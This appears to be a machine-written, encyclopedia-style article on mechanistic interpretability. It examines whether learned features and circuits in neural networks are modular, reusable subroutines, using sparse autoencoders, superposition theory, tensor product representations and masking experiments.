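# Composable subroutines and circuits in neural networks: whether learned features are modular units of computation

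## What it means for a learned feature to act as a subroutine

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, joined by connections with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. The trained network may translate or do arithmetic without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out, by looking for parts inside the network and the job each part does.

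In ordinary software, a subroutine is a stretch of code with one job, such as sorting a list, that the rest of the program calls wherever that job comes up. A programmer can use it without knowing how it works, and can replace it with another that does the same job. Researchers have not settled whether trained networks contain anything comparable. If they do, a researcher could explain a large network piece by piece and repair one piece without breaking the others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, name model editing and safety interventions as applications that already assume this modularity. If each computation instead runs through many overlapping parts, a labelled list of parts is at best a useful approximation.

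### The parts of a transformer

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. This is commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron in an image network might give a large output when one patch of the picture contains a curve, and zero otherwise.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions: at "he" in "Tom lost his keys, so he", a head might copy over what the stream at "Tom" contains. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) is a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. It might take a stream that holds "Eiffel Tower" and add something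 about Paris. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the stream at one position when the layer starts, and each head $h$ also receives the streams at earlier positions. Every part adds its output to the stream, so the stream is the sum of what earlier parts contributed, and a part in layer 20 can use the output of a part in layer 3. In principle, any number of later parts could use the same output.

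Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are the coarse units, or components. Li and Subramani compared models of roughly two to four billion weights each, which have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Anyone looking for subroutines has to decide early on whether to count components or neurons as the parts.

### Features, and where the claim comes from

The idea that networks have natural parts took its current form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), which studies InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning fixed weightings of the neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case). The second is that weights join features into circuits. The third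 is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay compares these to three claims about cells that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong, and argues that a strong claim is worth stating even at that risk.

Olah and colleagues' most detailed example is a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When the team generated images to excite one of these neurons, the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture, one detector's activation fell as its neighbour's rose. They also built a replacement detector by hand, setting all its weights from their account of how the original works, and it behaved much like the original. Detectors for circles and spirals in later layers use the curve detectors' outputs, which is close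 to calling a subroutine. Olah and colleagues call these later features the "clients" of the earlier ones.

The evidence for recurrence was weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four vision networks and described their evidence as anecdotal. Recurrence also differs from reuse, since two networks may both develop curve detectors even if neither uses them for more than one purpose.

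*Zoom In* also reports an awkward case, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though not because of anything these have in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. More than thirty years earlier, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) had described codes in which units are normally shared like this. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items, whereas a local representation gives each item its own unit. Distributed representations help a network generalise. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also alter the effect of every similar pattern, so the network becomes more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions.

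Hinton and colleagues treated shared neurons as compatible with modularity. Their network for "chimpanzees like onions" has one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for what they like, with a distributed pattern inside each group. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So finding that neurons are shared tells us little by itself about whether a network is modular. Separate parts might still exist at a larger scale, or a pattern over many neurons might itself be a part.

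### From neurons to latents

Most current work bets on the pattern. A direction is a pattern with an adjustable strength, and a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Nobody can list these directions by looking at the neurons, so researchers train a second, simpler network to propose them. The usual choice is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a small number of active units:

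$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly entry $i$ fires, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$, whose first term penalises reconstruction error. The second term sums the magnitudes of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

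Each entry of $z$ is a latent, whereas a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Early papers did not distinguish the two, as one reply in the forum thread *What is a circuit?* points out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, do so because the method has to establish that latents match the model's own features. The size of the dictionary is not evidence of a match, since the researcher chooses it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, scaled SAEs from a one-layer toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Shi and colleagues estimate that about 12 million of the 34 million latents in one dictionary for that model ever fire.

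A transcoder uses the same encoder and decoder but a different target. Its input $x$ is the input to an MLP block, and training compares its output with the output of that block:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE latent describes the network's state at one point, while a transcoder latent represents a step from one state to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues found a transcoder latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that responds most to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. Transcoders can also be wide, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ones with 163,840 latents for each MLP block.

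Transcoders have one property that bears directly on subroutines. Along the direct path through the residual stream, latent $i$ in one layer contributes

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of latent $j$ in a later layer, where $d_i$ is the decoder column of the first latent and $e_j$ the encoder row of the second. Only $z_i$ changes with the prompt. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text, so a researcher can ask how two latents connect in general. SAE latents on either side of an MLP block allow no such general statement, because the strength of the link depends on how the block's neurons respond to the particular input. An experiment on one sentence may show that a Polish-surname latent drives some later latent, and still leave open whether English surnames would drive it equally well. Shi and colleagues add a caution: the fixed product describes the transcoder, and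 it describes the model only as far as the transcoder is a good copy of the MLP block.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that is causally responsible for some behaviour. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write it as a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every part inside the circuit and a 0 for every part outside. To check a proposed circuit they run the network with the activations

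$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \tilde{a},$$

where $a$ holds the normal activations on that input, $\tilde{a}$ holds stand-in values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The circuit is faithful if this reduced network still reproduces the full network's output, minimal if it contains no idle parts, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the behaviour needs.

Ablation switches a part off by replacing its value with zero or with its average over some set of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work on neurons that respond to French text, in which ablating one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently detect French well and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

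Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model continues "2 + 3 =" with 5 and "2 + 4 =" with 6. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first changes the 5 to a 6, that output carries the information that distinguishes the two sums. Steering is a less precise method, in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. For example, adding a direction for French while the model processes an English prompt might produce a French continuation.

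All of these interventions show that a part *can* change the output, but not how the network ordinarily produces it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching along a chosen direction can have exactly the intended effect on behaviour and still mislead the researcher about what the model uses.

### Representing a feature and computing with it

Discussions of features often conflate two claims. The first is that a network represents sparse features, which a person with the right dictionary could find in its activations. The second is that the network uses those features as its units of computation, so that later layers take them as inputs and the whole computation consists of operations on them. Features act as subroutines only if the second claim is true, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its own mostly provides evidence for the first.

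An SAE latent can be easy to interpret without matching anything the model uses as a unit. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with an imagined model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents trained on these activations could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", so that each object activates two latents. It could also learn a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each object activates only one. The SAE will learn the second dictionary because it is sparser. Each latent then has an obvious label and fires exactly when it should, but the later layers don't treat "blue square" as a unit. The post describes this as finding features of the activations and missing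 the features of the model.

A converse problem arises when the network uses a part that no dictionary of input properties would list. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a counter in a program loop. The counter has a simple and exact role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a person who looked only at the inputs that make it large would struggle to say what it is. The essay accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts the strong version, that the computation involves only directions. It also notes that a label may explain little. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" is a poor explanation of how it does so, because the recognition has already happened by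 the time the feature is active. In a later review of the essay, its author judged that the strong view had lost much of its following, and that SAEs are more useful as approximate tools for exploration than as a way to find the model's true variables. The review leaves open whether that use justifies developing them.

Shi and colleagues divide the range between the two claims into six levels. At the first, something about the feature can be predicted from the activations. At the second, a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value accurately, and at the third, the feature's direction is known. At the fourth, the model behaves as before when the researcher replaces the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed. At the sixth, an account in terms of features predicts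 the outcome of interventions that were not used to build it. The lowest levels are easy to reach, since many properties of the input can be read even from networks with random weights. The claim that a latent is a subroutine belongs to the top two levels.

### Five tests

A subroutine in a network is a part that performs one function, serves several tasks, and keeps the same function when combined with other parts. The part may be a latent, a head or a whole circuit. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, separated the first two properties, specialisation and reuse, and treated both as matters of degree. The third property is also a matter of degree.

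1. *Constancy*: the part does the same thing in every context in which it is active. A label taken from the texts that excite a latent most is weak evidence for this. The author of the DeepMind essay found latents in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit, while their strongest examples across the whole dataset suggested something narrower. (Consistency, in Li and Subramani's sense, is another matter: it is the degree to which the same units recur in the circuits of different examples of one task.)

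2. *Reuse*: several tasks that need the function use the same part. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that has to work out both $a \times b$ and $(c + d) \times e$. With one multiplier for both, everything the network learns about multiplying from one expression helps with the other. A network with two separate multipliers could get every answer right and still fail this test.

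3. *Specificity*: tasks that do not need the function do not depend on the part. Csordás and colleagues check this by finding the weights that a network needs for one operation, say addition, and deleting exactly those. Addition should then fail and multiplication survive.

4. *Separability*: a researcher can take the part out, or move its output into another run, without disturbing the rest. Specificity concerns the scores on other tasks, whereas separability concerns the other parts, which should go on doing what they did before. Since removing anything at all costs a network some capacity, Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size and type.

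5. *Composition*: parts in combination give the result that their separate functions predict. Mondorf and colleagues work with string-editing operations, where the prediction is easy to state: "repeat" is "copy" done twice. Reuse does not guarantee composition, as Csordás and colleagues point out, and a network may also compose its parts correctly while keeping a fresh copy of each for every occasion.

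Reuse and specificity pull against each other. The more tasks a part serves, the harder it is to show that it belongs to any of them. Li and Subramani's measure makes the conflict visible. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when a researcher removes the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap for $A$ is then

$$\Delta_A^A - \text{mean}_{B \neq A}\, \Delta_A^B ,$$

the damage from removing the task's own circuit minus the average damage from removing the others. Take an invented case with six tasks, where $A$ loses 40 points without its own circuit, mainly because that circuit contains an adder. One other task also does sums, and its circuit contains the same adder, so removing that circuit costs $A$ 40 points as well. The remaining four circuits cost $A$ 2 points each. The average over the other five is 9.6, and the gap is 30.4. Now replace those four tasks with four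 more that do sums through the same adder. The gap falls to zero, although nothing about the adder has changed.

A fair test must therefore begin by defining the function the part is supposed to perform. Before ablating anything, the researcher sorts tasks into those that need this function and those that do not. The part counts as reused only if it matters in at least two tasks that need the function, preferably dissimilar ones, such as a sum written in digits and a sum inside a word problem. It counts as specific only if removing it harms the other tasks no more than a random removal of the same size would.

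It is hard to tell whether a part that every task needs is a subroutine. Li and Subramani observe that such a part reveals little about how the model performs any one task, which is true if we look only at accuracy. The part might be a subroutine that every task uses, much as nearly every program calls a routine to print its output. Or it might be several unrelated mechanisms that happen to sit in one MLP block. Removing it lowers accuracy in both cases, so the researcher has to look at the errors themselves. A model without its adder should give wrong sums in well-formed sentences. If the sentences are malformed too, the part was doing more than adding.

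## What theory predicts when many features share the same neurons

Each of these tests requires changing one part while leaving the others alone. Superposition makes this difficult, because changing one feature also changes every feature whose direction overlaps with it. The larger the overlaps, the more this undermines the idea that features are separate parts. A short calculation can estimate the size of the overlaps.

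### How much overlapping features interfere

Suppose that a layer's activation vector $h$ is a sum of feature directions $w_j$, each of length 1 and each multiplied by the strength $f_j$ of its feature. A later part of the network reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$:

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from the other active features. If the directions are random in $d$ dimensions, a typical overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size and is as often negative as positive. This is because we can rotate the axes so that $w_i$ lies along the first one, which makes the dot product the first coordinate of $w_j$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $w_j$ add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. When $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their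 contributions partly cancel. The squares of these contributions add up to about $k/d$, so the typical interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. The typical overlap between two random feature directions is about 0.036, and fifty active features together produce noise of about 0.26 on a signal of 1. At a width of 4,096, the noise falls to about 0.11. For a given width, the noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the layer could represent. This is why theories of superposition rely heavily on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time.

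A neuron can remove much of this noise with a threshold. With a bias of −0.5, its ReLU outputs zero until the reading passes 0.5. At width 4,096, an absent feature reaches 0.5 only when the noise is about 4.5 times its typical size. This happens roughly three times in a million, or 0.3 false detections per input in a layer with 100,000 features. At width 768, the threshold is less than twice the typical size of the noise, and about 2.5% of absent features pass it, producing 2,500 false detections alongside fifty genuine ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false detections to about twenty, but the neuron then also misses a third of the features that are present. Noise that passes the threshold is indistinguishable from signal in the next layer.

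Real feature directions are not random, and their arrangement can make features easier or harder to recover. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees. When one is active, the readouts for the other two are −0.5, a ReLU sets them to zero, and recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the layer's state is the same as if none were active, so no decoder can recover them. Training can limit interference by giving opposed directions to features that rarely occur together. Interference accumulates when features that occur together have overlaps of the same sign. Fifty such overlaps of 0.036 add up to 1.8, nearly twice the signal.

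### Computing with shared neurons

A subroutine has to compute something new from the features it reads. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a simple case, which is computing the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features that are each on or off. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, but it would need 499,500 neurons for a thousand features.

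Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether features 3 and 7 are both on, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both are on, every one of these neurons outputs at least 1. If not, only the few whose subsets contain two or more active features fire, and the average stays near zero. The later layer can therefore read "3 and 7" along a fixed direction, even though no single neuron is dedicated to computing it.

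The number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of $\log m$, or as roughly $\sqrt{m}$ when the inputs are in superposition. These rates hold for very large $m$. Shi and colleagues show that for a million features, the factor $\log^8 m$ alone is about 25 billion, while using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons. If the unstated constant is 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, which multiplies the width by 100, the shared design would need about 2.5 trillion neurons, more than using one per pair. The theorem establishes that neurons can share this work, but it gives little indication of how many neurons a network of practical size would save.

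Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, so finding a direction for "French and legal" in a real model does not show that training put it there or that anything uses it. They also show that a feature can be readable and still useless for further computation. If a read-off direction gives a value within some small $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 on every input, a later layer can combine the feature with others. But if a flat boundary merely separates inputs with the feature from those without it, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to that boundary, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features separable.

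A layer can store far more features than it can compute. The number of nearly orthogonal directions available for storage grows exponentially with the layer's width, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ new features. The weights must specify which pairs to combine and where to put each result, and a list of $m'$ such instructions takes about $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer has about $n^2$ weights, each holding a fixed number of bits. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about 1.4 million features, ignoring constants. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, makes no errors, and can feed its outputs into another copy of itself.

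Their strict assumptions are that features are either on or off, only a few are on at once, and the network has a fixed number of layers. The bound also applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out *any* list of instructions of a given length. A list with a regular pattern can need a far smaller network, and the task Hänni and colleagues chose, "every pair", is extremely regular.

A subroutine will usually be larger than one gate. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, ask how many whole circuits fit into one network. Take $T$ circuits, each $c$ neurons wide, inside a network with $N$ neurons per layer, and let $z$ circuits be active at a time. From the second layer on, the noise in an active circuit is about

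$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,c^2}{N^2}}.$$

In a network of 4,096 neurons, where each circuit is eight neurons wide and ten circuits are active at once, the noise is about 0.20 with a thousand circuits and 0.62 with ten thousand. It accumulates across layers and doubles by the fifth. To control the noise even in the worst cases, the number of circuits, $T$, must stay below about $N^2/(z^2c^2)$, which is about 2,600 here. This estimate omits constants and logarithmic factors that could change it considerably.

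The noise reaches an active circuit through the idle ones. In the first layer, active circuits leak into neurons that belong to idle circuits, and in the second layer the noise leaks back. The idle circuits' weights are still in the matrix, so all $T$ circuits can pass noise along. The construction works because the idle circuits' ReLUs stay at zero when their inputs are small, which blocks most of the return path. Otherwise the noise would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tc/N}$ per layer, which exceeds 1 whenever the circuits together need more neurons than the network has.

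Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict from this that each circuit in a deep network uses only a small fraction of the neurons, because every neuron that passes signal also passes noise. The noise does not return in a network with a single computing layer, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits for the pairwise-AND task in such a network. One-layer toy models may therefore be a poor guide to deep networks.

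The two assumptions that matter most for subroutines are that the circuits have unrelated weights and that none takes another's output as its input. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that similar circuits could share machinery, but that their errors might then add up systematically, whereas unrelated errors would partly cancel. They also warn that the capacity estimate may not apply directly to circuits that feed into one another. The best-developed theory therefore covers separate programs in one network much better than it covers a program whose parts call each other.

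### Distributed codes with separable parts

A pattern over shared neurons can itself be a separate part, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the neurons hold two features, with directions $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, so that both neurons respond to both features. If the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, the neurons hold about 2.12 and 0.71. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the readings along $u$ and $v$ to 0.5 and −0.5, so the ablation corrupts both features. Subtracting everything along $u$ instead reduces the first feature to 0 and leaves the second at exactly 1. The features are therefore fully separable along their directions even though they share both neurons, but a researcher who ablated only neurons would not discover this.

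A part of the network that reads the residual stream through a weight matrix can use $u$ and $v$ as easily as it uses single neurons. But a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and its effect on a mixture of two features depends on both, so features that are separable when they enter an MLP block may not be processed separately inside it.

Adding up features also loses word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Smolensky, describes it using fillers (here the animals) and roles (here chaser and chased). Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector binds the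 two and gives a matrix. The sum of these matrices represents the whole sentence.

Let *cat* be $(1,2)$ and *dog* be $(3,1)$, and let *chaser* be $(1,1)$ and *chased* be $(1,-1)$. With the verb left out, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

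The reverse sentence gives a different matrix, with rows $(4,2)$ and $(3,-1)$. Multiplying the first matrix by the *chaser* vector and dividing by 2, the squared length of that vector, gives the animal that is chasing, $(1,2)$, or *cat*. The same operation with *chased* gives $(3,1)$, or *dog*. A linear operation thus recovers each animal exactly, even though every number in the matrix mixes both. Exact recovery requires linearly independent role vectors, so interference returns when there are more roles than dimensions.

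Smolensky developed this scheme during a dispute with the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain in a symbol system, because both thoughts contain the same parts and the system's rules operate on those parts. On their view, a neural network either lacks such parts, which leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them and is just one way of building a symbol system. Smolensky used tensor products to try to escape this dilemma. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that constituents of this kind have no causal effect. A computer that stores the sentence "John loves Mary" also stores the word "John", whereas a network that holds the matrix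 above stores four numbers, and the *cat* vector is not among them. Smolensky granted that the activities of individual units are the causes, but maintained that the constituents explain what those activities achieve.

The worked example suggests that whether a constituent has a causal role depends on the weights applied to the vector, and can't be determined from the vector alone. Suppose a later neuron takes half of each entry in the first row and adds them. Its input is $(4-2)/2 = 1$, the first coordinate of *cat*. Replacing the dog with any other animal leaves this input the same, while replacing the cat changes it. The chaser, here the cat, is therefore a cause of the neuron's behavior in the ordinary experimental sense. A neuron that takes only the top-left entry as input responds to both animals, so for that neuron the chaser is not a unit. Fodor and McLaughlin still have a fair point,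 since tensor products don't guarantee that a network has the right weights.

McCoy and colleagues have evidence that trained networks often use tensor-product representations. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the internal vectors of seven language models, and replacing the vectors with the formula's output changed the models' behaviour little. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the role of the object's adjective, and the model then behaved as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer. The formula even worked for pairings of words and roles absent from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject, which is the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. However, the formula describes the vectors without identifying the weights that unbind words from their roles.

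A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could represent the same sentence with a separate latent for each pairing of word and role, such as "cats as subject". McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store pairings this way, because they would need an enormous number of separate vectors. A dictionary that lists these pairings has the same fault as one with a latent for "blue square".

### Why training might favour separate parts

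A network *can* keep its parts separate, but the constructions so far give no reason why training should make it do so. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, propose a reason, based on what a network has to keep track of in order to predict text. Imagine that two hidden dials, each with three settings, jointly determine the next token. To predict well, the network needs a belief about the dials. A joint belief assigns a probability to each of the nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the ninth follows from the rest. Two separate beliefs take two numbers each, four in all. For $N$ factors with $d_n$ states each, the two options need

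$$\prod_{n} d_n - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n} (d_n - 1)$$

dimensions. For five factors with three states each, that is 242 against 10.

The smaller representation loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the network has seen the tokens, learning more about one dial would reveal nothing about the other. Otherwise it loses information. For example, if the tokens show that both dials have the same setting but not which one, each separate belief still assigns a probability of one third to every setting, and the representation doesn't record that the dials match.

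Under the Factored World Hypothesis, transformers are biased towards the factored form, with one subspace per factor at right angles to the others, even where the joint form would predict better. Shai and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on synthetic sequences from five such factors. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, where the joint form would have needed 135. Larger models with spare capacity gave similar results. They then replaced some tokens at random. This made the factors dependent on one another, because each token now carried information about all five or about none. The activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to recover the lost accuracy.

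Each factor in these networks occupies a plane, and nearby points in the plane stand for similar beliefs. A dictionary of single directions would cut such a plane into several latents, none of which is the factor. (Curved representations, which researchers have found in language models, raise the same problem.)

The hypothesis explains separation, but a subroutine must also be reused. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to training data from many sources, building on a theory of such mixtures in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai). Suppose that $K$ sources share a mechanism, as programs in different languages share the same algorithms. Tracking the mechanism takes $s$ dimensions, and tracking what is specific to each source takes $u$ dimensions per source. A network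 that represents the mechanism separately for every source needs $K(s+u)$ dimensions, while one that represents it once needs $s + Ku$. With 20 sources, $s = 10$ and $u = 5$, the totals are 300 and 110, though both networks make identical predictions. The difference grows with every source that shares the mechanism, so varied data should favour storing it once. A later section covers experiments on coding models that test whether functions and programming languages separate in this way.

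Sharing saves the space needed to track a mechanism's state. A network could keep one copy of that state but update it with different weights for each source, sharing a variable without sharing a subroutine. A network can also predict well without having a shared state that researchers can find. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial mixture of eight "languages" and three "functions". Some could attend only to the last eight tokens and others to the whole sequence, and both kinds predicted equally well. The team then tried to set the function and language together by adding two separately estimated changes to the internal state at a fixed place in the text. This worked in 99% of trials with the model limited to eight tokens and 9% with the full-attention model. A model that can always look back has less need to carry a summary forward, though it may keep a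 reusable state somewhere the team did not look.

### Features and holism about meaning

Holism in the philosophy of language is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. Learned features suggest a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" combines simpler elements such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Grindrod (2026) defends holism against this rival in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

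Grindrod first distinguishes reconstructing words from breaking down their meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be interchangeable. Anyone could rebuild the words from a stock of strips, but no strip would be a unit of meaning. Latents, unlike strips, have readable labels, so Grindrod examines those. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents of a small model are noticeably active. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", and the others to "-ing" endings, first-person narration and verbs about the body. The strongest latent carries nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the analysis has hardly broken that meaning down. Labels sampled from a larger model include roofing materials and air conditioning, which are no more basic than the meanings of ordinary words. Grindrod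 concludes that features are further nodes in the network of meanings, alongside words.

He adds the condition that the features must be countable. Directions form a continuum, and if there were always another feature between any two, no list of nodes could be complete. He answers that nothing meaningful lies halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*.

That pair is too easy a case, because there are meaningful points between red and orange, or between warm and hot. Grindrod also allows that gradable words such as "tall" may be continuous. A better defence would appeal to noise, which limits later layers to distinguishing a finite number of directions. His evidence, one hand-picked word and about fifty machine-written labels, is also thin for so general a claim, but it does count against the idea that latents are atoms of meaning. Whether they are units of computation is a separate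 question, because a latent for "-ing" endings could be an excellent subroutine for grammar while contributing little to the meaning of "growing".

Superposition poses a more serious difficulty for the holist. The closeness of two features is the overlap between their directions, but this overlap also produces the interference that a threshold has to remove. The same overlap cannot be both meaning and noise for a given pair. In 768 dimensions, unrelated features overlap by about 0.036 through crowding alone, so only overlaps well above that level could count as relations of meaning.

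## Experiments on networks built or trained so that the parts are known

Only experiments on trained networks can show whether training produces separate parts. Ordinary language models are hard to start with because nobody knows in advance which parts they should contain. Several teams have instead trained networks on tasks they assembled from known pieces, then searched the networks for parts that correspond to those pieces.

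### Deleting half of a two-part task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, gave image networks an odd-one-out puzzle with four pictures. In three of them, one shape lay inside another and touched it, and the fourth picture broke this rule. A network could solve the puzzle by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by learning a single template for the whole arrangement. Lepori and colleagues call the first approach structural compositionality.

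To look for the "inside" check, they froze the trained network and trained a mask of 0s and 1s over its weights. They favored masks that kept few weights but still let the network solve a puzzle about "inside" alone. Gradient methods can't adjust entries that jump between 0 and 1, so they started with a smooth curve for each entry and made it steeper until it was nearly a step. The weights that the mask kept are a candidate subroutine.

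They then used two sets of puzzles. In one, the odd picture failed only on "inside", and in the other it failed only on "touching". If the checks are separate, the candidate alone should do well on "inside" and badly on "touching", and the network without the candidate should do the opposite. If the network uses a template, its scores on the two sets should rise and fall together.

The team tested two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on every pairing of three checks (inside, touching and the number of shapes). They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on grammatical agreement. The odd sentence in a language puzzle might be "the picture by the ministers interest people", and the two checks are whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular. They left out a vision transformer because it did not reach 90% on any of the puzzles.

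The candidates always did better on their own check than on the other. But deleting the candidate produced a significant gap between the two checks in only 8 of 16 cases, by Lepori and colleagues' statistics. In ResNet50, deleting either candidate produced a significant gap when the puzzle combined "inside" with number, and neither deletion did when it combined "inside" with "touching". When the puzzle combined number with "touching", only deleting the "touching" candidate produced one.

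Lepori and colleagues suggest that this last network has a small module for "touching" and computes number more diffusely, but their weight counts complicate that account. In two of the three networks they trained on this puzzle, the mask for number kept less than 3% of the weights it could choose from, while the mask for "touching" kept at least 30%. The few weights in the number mask were enough to compute number, yet deleting them did not harm number in particular. Either the network had another way to compute number, or the same weights also helped compute "touching".

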